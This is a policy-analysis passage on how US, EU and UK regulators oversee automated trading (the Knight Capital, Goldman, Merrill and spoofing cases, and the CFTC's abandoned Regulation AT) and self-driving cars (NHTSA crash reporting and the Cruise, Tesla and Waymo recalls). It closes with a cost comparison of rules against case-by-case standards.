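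The SEC's rule plainly outlawed naked access. For everything else, it required controls to be "reasonably designed", a phrase commenters generally liked. The SEC declined to set a "one-size-fits-all" standard because a broker for small investors needs different controls from a broker for high-frequency traders. After full notice and comment, which drew 47 letters, the central question of what counts as reasonable was still open.

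### Knight Capital

Regulators drew their first lesson from Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a small oversight in installing software nearly destroyed the firm.

Knight used an automated router to divide each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

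In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

On the morning of August 1, before trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, the flag triggered Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

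In 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

Knight settled in October 2013 for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC 2013), although exchanges had already disciplined two firms. Knight's trading loss was 38 times the penalty, so other brokers hardly needed the fine as a deterrent. The SEC's explanation of what Knight should have done was more useful to them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised brokers to compare their own systems with the SEC's order against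 Knight, because the agency had issued no formal guidance on the rule.

Knight had controls, but most acted before orders reached the router. The SEC found that Knight also needed a check at the last point before the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped new orders when the account passed the limit. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC concluded that a capital limit must cut off orders automatically. It also faulted Knight for having no second check on new code, no retest of the old code, and no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

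The SEC also held in the order that Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

WilmerHale's lawyers noticed that several of these points resembled Regulation SCI, an SEC proposal on the technology of exchanges and other major trading systems. The SEC had not yet adopted the proposal, which would not have applied to most brokers. The SEC was thus using a settlement to ask brokers for precautions it was still consulting on for exchanges.

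The precautions were ordinary, and Knight, unlike Chenery in 1947, had a published rule to read, so the order hardly seems an unfair surprise. But the order is weak as guidance because the SEC reasoned backward from an accident. A second technician could have prevented this one, but some precaution could have prevented almost any accident, and a broker cannot take them all. The order gives little help in deciding which ones a careful firm may leave out. SEC staff published answers to common questions about the rule in April 2014, according to Mondaq, a legal news site, about three years after brokers first had to comply.

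### What later settlements added

Later cases involved firms that had the right kinds of controls but had set them badly or could not rely on them. In August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned provisional options orders into live ones, all priced at $1, and the firm sent about 16,000 to exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman had price checks, but the SEC (2015) found them unreasonably wide before the market opened. It also had circuit breakers that shut off orders when messages came too fast, but an employee lifted several of them. Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, which the SEC treated as a separate failure. The firm paid $7 million. It had lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million if exchanges had not canceled or repriced many of the trades, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

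Latour Trading, a high-frequency firm, shared software with its parent company, and some of the parent's employees could change the code without Latour's knowledge. One of their changes led Latour to send millions of orders that broke rules on getting the best available price. The SEC's *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* (2015) treats this as a failure to meet the requirement that a broker have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks. Latour paid a $5 million penalty and gave up about $3 million more in profits, exchange rebates and interest.

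Merrill Lynch set its trading limits so high that they blocked almost nothing. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, roughly 63 days of normal trading. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports at least 15 market disruptions, including two in which a company's share price briefly fell by 99 percent. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the highest penalty under the rule, and cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

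By the end of 2016, a broker could learn from these settlements where to put its controls, who should be able to change them, and that a limit must be low enough to matter, but not how low. The SEC did not endorse Merrill's 50,000-share limit for other firms. None of the four firms fought the charges, so no court reviewed the SEC's reading of "reasonably designed" in these cases.

Sokol (2016), in *High Frequency Litigation*, argues that the SEC was working on the wrong problem. Its cases had little to do with the firms' speed and did not address wider complaints that high-frequency trading harms the market. Sokol would put more effort into research and market design, and points out that in 2014 enforcement took about a third of the SEC's budget while the division responsible for trading rules took 5.5 percent. Sokol's argument fairly describes the market access cases, since Knight's mistake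 would have been a mistake at any speed. But the market access rule was meant to prevent accidents, and the settlements made it more specific. They could not have resolved whether very fast trading is good for investors, because no firm's accident raised that question.

### The ban on spoofing

In spoofing, by contrast, the software worked and the offense lay in the trader's purpose. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten contracts at a slightly better price. The trader offers them, then places orders to buy 500 just below the current price. Other traders' programs treat the large orders as a sign of heavy demand and raise their bids. The trader sells the ten contracts and cancels the orders for 500 before anyone can fill them.

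Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US law passed after the financial crisis. The act defined spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". But traders cancel orders for many good reasons. A program may withdraw an offer when the price moves, and some standard orders are cancelled automatically unless they are filled at once.

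The CFTC published nonbinding guidance in May 2013. It gave four examples of spoofing, such as placing and canceling several orders to create a false impression of demand, or flooding an exchange's system to slow down other traders. Under the guidance, recklessness was not enough to count as spoofing, and neither was a good-faith attempt to trade, even if the trader later canceled the order. A single order could break the law without being part of a wider pattern.

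Two months later, in the first settlement under the ban, Michael Coscia and the firm Panther Energy Trading agreed to pay the CFTC $2.8 million and stop trading for a year. Larger firms also settled later, including Citigroup, which paid $25 million in January 2017 over spoofing by five of its traders and its failure to supervise them properly. Prosecutors also used the ban, charging the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015 over his alleged part in the Flash Crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year.

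Coscia had settled with the CFTC but then faced criminal charges, and a jury convicted him in November 2015. On appeal, he argued that the ban was too vague to enforce and that the CFTC had published no guidance when he made the trades in autumn 2011. He also compared his trades to lawful orders that traders place knowing they may have to cancel them.

A federal appeals court rejected these arguments in August 2017. It held that the statute's definition had given Coscia enough warning, so the missing guidance did not matter. The court reasoned that a lawful order that cancels itself is still meant to trade if its conditions are met, while Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid being filled. The evidence was unusually strong. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders but 0.08 percent of the large ones, and the programmer who wrote the software testified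 that the large orders were meant to move the market.

A defendant with less lopsided figures and no such witness would have a better chance. Even so, within seven years the courts gave the spoofing ban a clearer meaning than the SEC's settlements gave to "reasonably designed". The courts had an easier job because Congress had already made intent the element to prove, and jurors are more used to judging intent than deciding how many engineers should check a server.

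### The rule the CFTC abandoned

After Knight's accident, the CFTC set out to write general standards for automated trading instead of waiting for cases. In September 2013, it published a concept paper asking the public what controls firms and exchanges should have. In November 2015, the commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT).

The proposal would have required checks on orders at the trading firm, the broker that handled its trades, and the exchange. It set standards for testing and monitoring trading programs. Some high-frequency firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. Firms would have had to keep copies of their source code, the human-readable instructions for their programs, and show them to the agency without a subpoena.

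The CFTC received 54 letters in the first round of comments, many of them opposing registration, the three layers of checks and the source code provision. After a public meeting in June 2016, it received another 19, all expressing concern. That November it issued a revised version with two layers of checks instead of three, but commenters still called it too prescriptive and too costly. Two public-interest groups, Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets, had complained that the 2015 version was not specific enough.

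By June 2020 the commission had new members, and they voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the proposal. At the same meeting they voted 4 to 1 to propose a replacement called the Risk Principles, which the CFTC adopted that December after seven years of work. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020), the principles apply only to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading, must check every electronic order before it trades, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Its rules and checks must be "reasonably designed", the same phrase the SEC had adopted in 2010.

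CFTC chairman Heath Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than half. Exchanges also knew more than the CFTC about the risks in their own systems. Commissioner Brian Quintenz believed every exchange already had suitable controls, so the principles merely codified existing practice.

Rostin Behnam, who voted against both measures, objected that the principles required nothing new of exchanges and left terms such as "market disruption" undefined. He also called them a "blank check", because after some future accident the CFTC could decide that an exchange's controls had been unreasonable all along. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when a surge of automated messages increased the data from one futures market tenfold. The exchange then raised its penalties, but Behnam thought that a CFTC requirement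 to limit messages could have prevented the episode.

Behnam complained that the principles required too little and that they might later require too much. An open standard can have both faults. It requires almost nothing of a well-run exchange until there is an accident, and then its meaning depends on how officials interpret the accident, as Knight found. Tarbert was also right that lists become outdated, but the CFTC could have dealt with that by requiring types of control and letting firms choose the settings.

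The futures industry helped shape the outcome. *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, FIA, reports that CFTC staff cited FIA's work on best practices when they presented the principles.

### The argument over source code

Access to source code caused more anger than any other part of Regulation AT. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman when it proposed the rule, argued that firms should preserve their code because investigators might need it to reconstruct a disruption. Supporters also noted that the CFTC already needed no subpoena to inspect many of the records of firms it regulated. On this view, a trading program was the modern equivalent of the order tickets that traders once filled in by hand.

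Trading firms replied that source code, unlike order tickets, reveals what a firm will do next as well as what it has done. A leak could give competitors a firm's whole strategy, and firms doubted that the agency could keep the code secure. Quintenz called the provision a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. To address these fears, the 2016 revision required a vote of the commissioners before staff could see any code, but this did not satisfy the opponents.

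The dispute was narrower than it sounded, because the CFTC could obtain code by subpoena under either version, and it still can. A firm can refuse a subpoena and make the agency persuade a judge, which protects the firm but takes time. The firms had the better argument about routine inspections, where the agency suspects nothing and a leak would be costly. Massad's argument was stronger for the hours after a crash. A rule that only required firms to preserve their code and hand it over after a serious disruption might have met both concerns.

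### More detailed rules in Europe

The EU set explicit rules for much of what US regulators had left open. Its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has applied since January 2018, along with RTS 6, a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm. Under RTS 6, a firm must test its programs before use and introduce them in a controlled way. It must have price limits, caps on the size and value of orders, and a "kill" function that cancels all its open orders at once. Alerts from live monitoring must arrive within five seconds. The firm must also assess its own compliance every year.

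A firm like Knight in Europe would have known beforehand that it needed a way to shut down all its trading. It would still have had to set its own cap on order size, because RTS 6 requires a cap but doesn't specify the amount. A European supervisor would also have had to judge whether Merrill's 5-million-share limit was acceptable.

Detailed rules did not prevent accidents either. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order. Prices fell sharply across Europe, especially in the Nordic countries. The United Kingdom had kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and in 2024 its regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million, partly because the trader had been able to dismiss a warning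 without reading all of it.

### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since examined how ten firms that trade with their own money comply with RTS 6. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Other controls varied widely. Some firms ran simple simulations that left out many market conditions, and some compliance staff did not understand the programs well enough to challenge the people who built them. A few firms had skipped parts of RTS 6 in their self-assessments. The FCA made two firms formally attest that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

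National supervisors in the EU had meanwhile come to apply the same rules differently. After the 2022 crash, they jointly checked firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, according to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*. Supervisors still needed guidance to apply the detailed rules consistently eight years after they took effect. On February 26, 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates them, published a nonbinding briefing on the areas where they differed, including testing, governance and the use of outside suppliers (ESMA, 2026). ESMA also clarified a basic point, that trading can be algorithmic even when a human intervenes, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*.

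The briefing also has a section on AI to help supervisors assess new risks as more firms use it in trading. AI makes at least one existing control harder to apply. Under RTS 6, firms must manage material changes to their programs, and the FCA found that most firms had a clear definition of a material change. A firm that retrains a model every night has to decide whether each new version meets that definition, much as a medical software company must decide whether an update needs a new FDA submission.

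US regulators have mostly relied on the rules they already have. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI, whether they build it or buy it. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive algorithms to steer their customers. A US broker that lets an AI model place orders is therefore still subject to the market access rule, and has to use settlements about older software to work out which controls are reasonable.

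## How did road-safety regulators come to oversee self-driving cars?

American carmakers certify their own vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, so they can deploy new software without prior approval, as trading firms can. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards and checks vehicles afterward, but it has no standard for how well software must drive.

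The existing standards cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that many of them were written for vehicles with a person behind a steering wheel and pedals. Most driverless taxis, or robotaxis, therefore still have a steering wheel, although nobody uses it to drive.

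NHTSA can act without a standard because the 1966 Act also requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A software recall can be an over-the-air update. The Act defines a defect circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". It therefore gave NHTSA power over driving software before any existed, but no test for telling a defect from ordinary bad driving.

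### A letter, a bulletin and some advice

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency's chief counsel replied in February 2016 that, for this design, NHTSA would treat the self-driving system as the driver. But Google would still need new rules or exemptions. The brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA declined to interpret the standard as allowing a computer to brake without one. For other standards, NHTSA accepted Google's reading but had no way to check compliance, because its test procedures were written for a human driver.

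In September 2016, NHTSA published an enforcement bulletin on defects in automated technology. It treated software as vehicle equipment, so unsafe software could be a defect, just as a cracked wheel could. The bulletin also covered systems that do much of the driving but rely on a person to take over. NHTSA said such a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers stop paying attention and does not adequately allow for an inattentive driver having to take control. This view had some legal support from a 1975 federal appeals court ruling that failures caused by foreseeable misuse of pickup trucks could support the finding of a defect.

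NHTSA also relied on voluntary guidance. Between 2016 and 2020, NHTSA and its parent department issued four documents on automated vehicles, and from 2017 they invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. By March 2026, 33 companies had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service. These assessments were little help in comparing companies, since a company could describe its safety measures without reporting how often its cars crashed.

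### The order to report crashes

NHTSA began collecting crash reports systematically in June 2021 through its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The agency issued the order under its power to demand information from "any person", so it did not need to write a rule. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

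The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a person to watch the road throughout. A company must report certain crashes if either system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave out a crash because the software handed back control just before it.

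NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment changed nothing of substance, and the second took effect in May 2023. The third, in force since June 2025, loosened several requirements.

| Requirement | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for severe crashes | One day | Five days |
| Severe crashes, automated driving | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | The same, but the pedestrian or cyclist must have been hit |
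| Severe crashes, driver assistance | The same list | A towed vehicle alone no longer counts |
| Lesser crashes, automated driving | Report monthly | Report monthly, generally if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Several companies involved | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Nothing new to report | Report monthly anyway | No report |

Most of these changes removed paperwork. The change for driver assistance matters more, because a crash that leaves a car needing a tow can now go unreported if no airbag deployed and nobody went to a hospital. NHTSA kept the 30-second window and the duty to report crashes that a company knows of only from a lawsuit or a news story. It also kept penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, according to its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

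The reports are more useful for alerting NHTSA to problems than for measuring safety. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order's data alone. Recording equipment also varies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Companies may also ask NHTSA not to disclose the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, which are details an outsider would need to work out why a crash happened.

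### State permits

States license drivers and enforce traffic law. Federal law bars them from setting their own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, but none covers automated driving. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles.

California requires companies to get a separate permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each stage: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have received permits to test without one. Because companies must apply for permission, California's officials can learn from the applications, as the FDA does but NHTSA mostly cannot.

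### Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

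Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that the staff knew about the dragging and meant for regulators to see it in the video. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA under the 2021 order also left it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

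California's DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide.

In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to update their software so that a car would stay stationary after a crash like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ten million miles is roughly what 750 average American drivers cover in a year.

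Cruise was later penalized for what it had left out of its accounts of the crash, not for the crash itself. The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500 in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations. In November, it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The fines were small compared with that sum, and losing the California permits did Cruise much more harm.

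No part of the car had broken, and a human driver had caused the first collision. Cruise still accepted that its software's dangerous response to a rare situation was a safety defect. Because Cruise never disputed the point, NHTSA did not have to decide how rare a dangerous response must be before it no longer counts as a defect.

The case also exposed a weakness in the reporting order. Cruise had filed a report on time but left out the most important fact. Cruise could be punished for its false reports, but NHTSA could tell they were false only because it had other evidence.

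### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was harder to judge because the company could always point out that the driver was supposed to be watching. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It noted that Autopilot needed the driver's full attention and that automatic braking systems of the time were not designed to handle crossing traffic.

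In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new investigation after 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By the time it finished in April 2024, its staff had reviewed 956 crashes. They found that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to brake or steer away. In 19 of those, it had been visible for at least ten seconds.

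Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

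NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another, called a recall query, into whether the update worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

By 2024, NHTSA was judging Autopilot by how people actually used it. Drivers misuse every car, for instance by speeding, and nobody treats a powerful engine as a defect, so NHTSA compared Tesla with other makers of driver assistance. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that allowed automatic steering in so many places. This gave NHTSA a usable criterion, somewhat as a predicate device does for the FDA. But the comparison would not work if every carmaker made the same mistake, and no court has tested it in this case because Tesla chose to recall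 the cars.

Over-the-air updates also ease the leniency problem that Givati describes, because sending 2 million cars a software update costs far less than bringing them into workshops. However, a company can send a weak fix quickly and close a case before anyone knows whether the fix works.

### Tesla and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with the company's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system, which still requires supervision. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2025). In June 2026, the agency opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special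 probe*, 2026). In October, it was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis was speeding in school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had recalled its software six times by the summer of 2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The recalls concerned low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, as well as towed vehicles, stopped school buses, flooded roads and highway construction zones. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the construction-zone recall followed 13 incidents in April and May, and that Waymo kept its cars off highways while it prepared an update.

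After Waymo's robotaxis returned to the freeways, California's DMV barred them from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said that three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls within days, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy for it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole fleet, although an earlier report gave 3,871.

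NHTSA is also checking an older Waymo recall. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to it had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have had some effect, since nearly a year had passed and the incident count isn't adjusted for how many school buses the cars met.

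Other developers can learn from Waymo's recalls that their cars must cope with floods, school buses and a police officer's hand signals, but not how reliably. The recalls also show that NHTSA can treat a behavior, such as driving dangerously near a school bus, as a defect even if the fleet is safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's own review of its first 7 million driverless miles, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

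### The demand over emergency scenes

In a letter dated July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) told all developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" across the industry. Some vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failing a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

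In its letter, NHTSA told developers to bring their solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of the month, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. It did not call the failing a defect, which would have triggered a duty to recall. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, points out that the letter named no company and set no performance standard. The letter is a good example of what Tim Wu meant by regulating through threats. It was quick and reached the whole industry, but a developer could not tell from it how fast a robotaxi has to move out of an ambulance's way.

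California had been more specific. Under new DMV rules, police can cite a robotaxi's owner for traffic violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would set both time limits nationally and require NHTSA to issue a rule within two years on how well automated vehicles must support emergency workers. The bill would follow the July letter with the kind of binding action that Cortez recommends after a threat.

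### Exemptions and the search for a standard

A company that wants to sell a vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals has to ask NHTSA first. The agency can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from particular standards if the company meets statutory conditions, which can include showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. Until 2026, NHTSA had granted only one such exemption for an automated vehicle, to Nuro's small delivery vehicle in 2020.

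Zoox, which Amazon owns, first tried to avoid asking for an exemption by certifying that its robotaxi, which has no manual controls, met the standards. NHTSA investigated that claim. It closed the inquiry in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations on the condition that Zoox remove or cover statements that the vehicle complied, according to The American Bazaar. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox a two-year commercial exemption. Zoox must keep reporting data, and NHTSA can adjust its oversight as the technology develops.

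Lawyers at Baker Donelson, in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, see the decision as a move toward judging vehicles by demonstrated performance. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, read it much more narrowly, telling Axios in *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) that NHTSA had confirmed that the quality of the driving system "is not a central consideration" in meeting the standards. Both readings can be right, because NHTSA can attach conditions about driving to an exemption, but a company whose car has the required equipment needs no exemption and so faces no such conditions.

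NHTSA makes far fewer vehicle rules than it once did, and by March 2026 it had completed only one on automated vehicles. That 2022 rule adapted crash-protection standards to cars without a driver's seat. The agency's newer proposals would remove obstacles for driverless cars by adapting requirements such as those for windshield defrosting and gear shifting, but they would not test how the cars drive.

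Standards for driving behavior are at an earlier stage. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group to gather data for them. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so a standard that only required careful driving would not qualify. NHTSA is also drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, covering subjects such as emergency scenes and remote assistance. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) suggests that this guidance could show what the agency regards as an unreasonable risk. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for further measures, including safety standards written for driverless vehicles, mandatory safety management systems, and a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws.

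### Britain's careful and competent driver

The British Parliament wrote a safety standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle as self-driving before its user can legally stop paying attention. The vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". When officials assess this, they must consult a statement of safety principles, which ministers write and Parliament can reject. Ministers must write the principles with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads will be safer overall because of them.

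The standard of a competent and careful driver specifies which drivers a self-driving car should be compared with, a question that the US defect provisions leave open. It is more demanding than the average level of safety on the road, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A machine could beat that average while driving worse than a sober adult who is paying attention. British courts already apply this standard when they judge careless driving.

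The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A company that withholds safety information from the authorities commits a crime, and the manager it has nominated to be responsible may be guilty too. Under this law, Cruise would have had a much clearer reason to disclose the dragging.

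The regulator's largest remaining task is to decide how to measure safety. Nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, and even a comparison with all drivers needs a great deal of evidence. About five people die for every billion miles of traffic on British roads. If a fleet had the same death rate, *r*, the chance that it would travel *n* miles without a death would be about e<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*, or 600 million miles. A regulator would need to see that many miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that the fleet was no worse than average. The company would probably have changed the software many times by then, so the early miles would be poor evidence about the current version. Regulators will have to rely on less serious crashes, simulations and test scenarios, and the Act contains no rules for weighing these.

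Officials will also have to decide how far good driving in one situation can make up for bad driving in another. Suppose a fleet injures half as many people as careful drivers would, but often blocks ambulances. The Act gives a little guidance. A low injury rate alone is not enough, because a vehicle travels legally only if its risk of committing a traffic offense is "acceptably low". But officials still have to decide what is acceptable. In June 2025, the government began gathering evidence for the safety principles and said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

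The Act's safety test would have made the Cruise crash an easy case, since a careful driver who had just hit someone would stop and look before moving the car. It would not have decided the Autopilot case, because it does not apply to systems that a driver must supervise. For those systems, Parliament addressed one likely cause of misuse by giving ministers power to ban marketing that could lead drivers to think a car can drive itself.

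## Does deciding case by case save time?

An agency that decides case by case can start when the first application arrives, while one that writes a rule has to do most of the work before anyone can use it. The value of that early start depends on how many cases follow. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. In Kaplow's terms, officials decide what a rule requires before companies act, and what a standard requires afterward, when they judge what a company has done. A rule usually costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time a company interprets it or an official applies it.

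"Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" is a standard in this sense. The FDA applies it before a product is sold but after the maker has designed and tested it.

### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose a rule on home breathing monitors would cost $3 million to write, counting everyone's time. With the rule, each application would cost $100,000 to prepare and review, because the maker would know which test to run. Without it, each would cost $250,000. The rule would save $150,000 per application and break even after 20 applications. At five applications a year, that would take four years. In general, the break-even number is *N* = *F* / (*s* − *r*), where *F* is the cost of writing the rule, *s* is the cost of a case without the rule and *r* is the cost of a case with it.

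Now suppose that after three years makers replace the pad with a radar sensor on the ceiling, and the agency has to rewrite the rule at the same cost. Only 15 applications arrive in that time, and they cost $4.5 million in total with the rule and $3.75 million without it. Deciding case by case is cheaper for as long as the technology keeps changing at that pace.

A rule is even harder to justify when it takes a long time to write. Suppose each generation of the technology lasts *T* years, the rule takes *D* years to write, and *m* applications arrive each year. The rule then covers *m*(*T* − *D*) applications, and it saves time only if that number is greater than the break-even number, *N*. For a technology that lasts six years, a rule written instantly would need between three and four applications a year to save time, while a rule that took four years to write would need more than ten.

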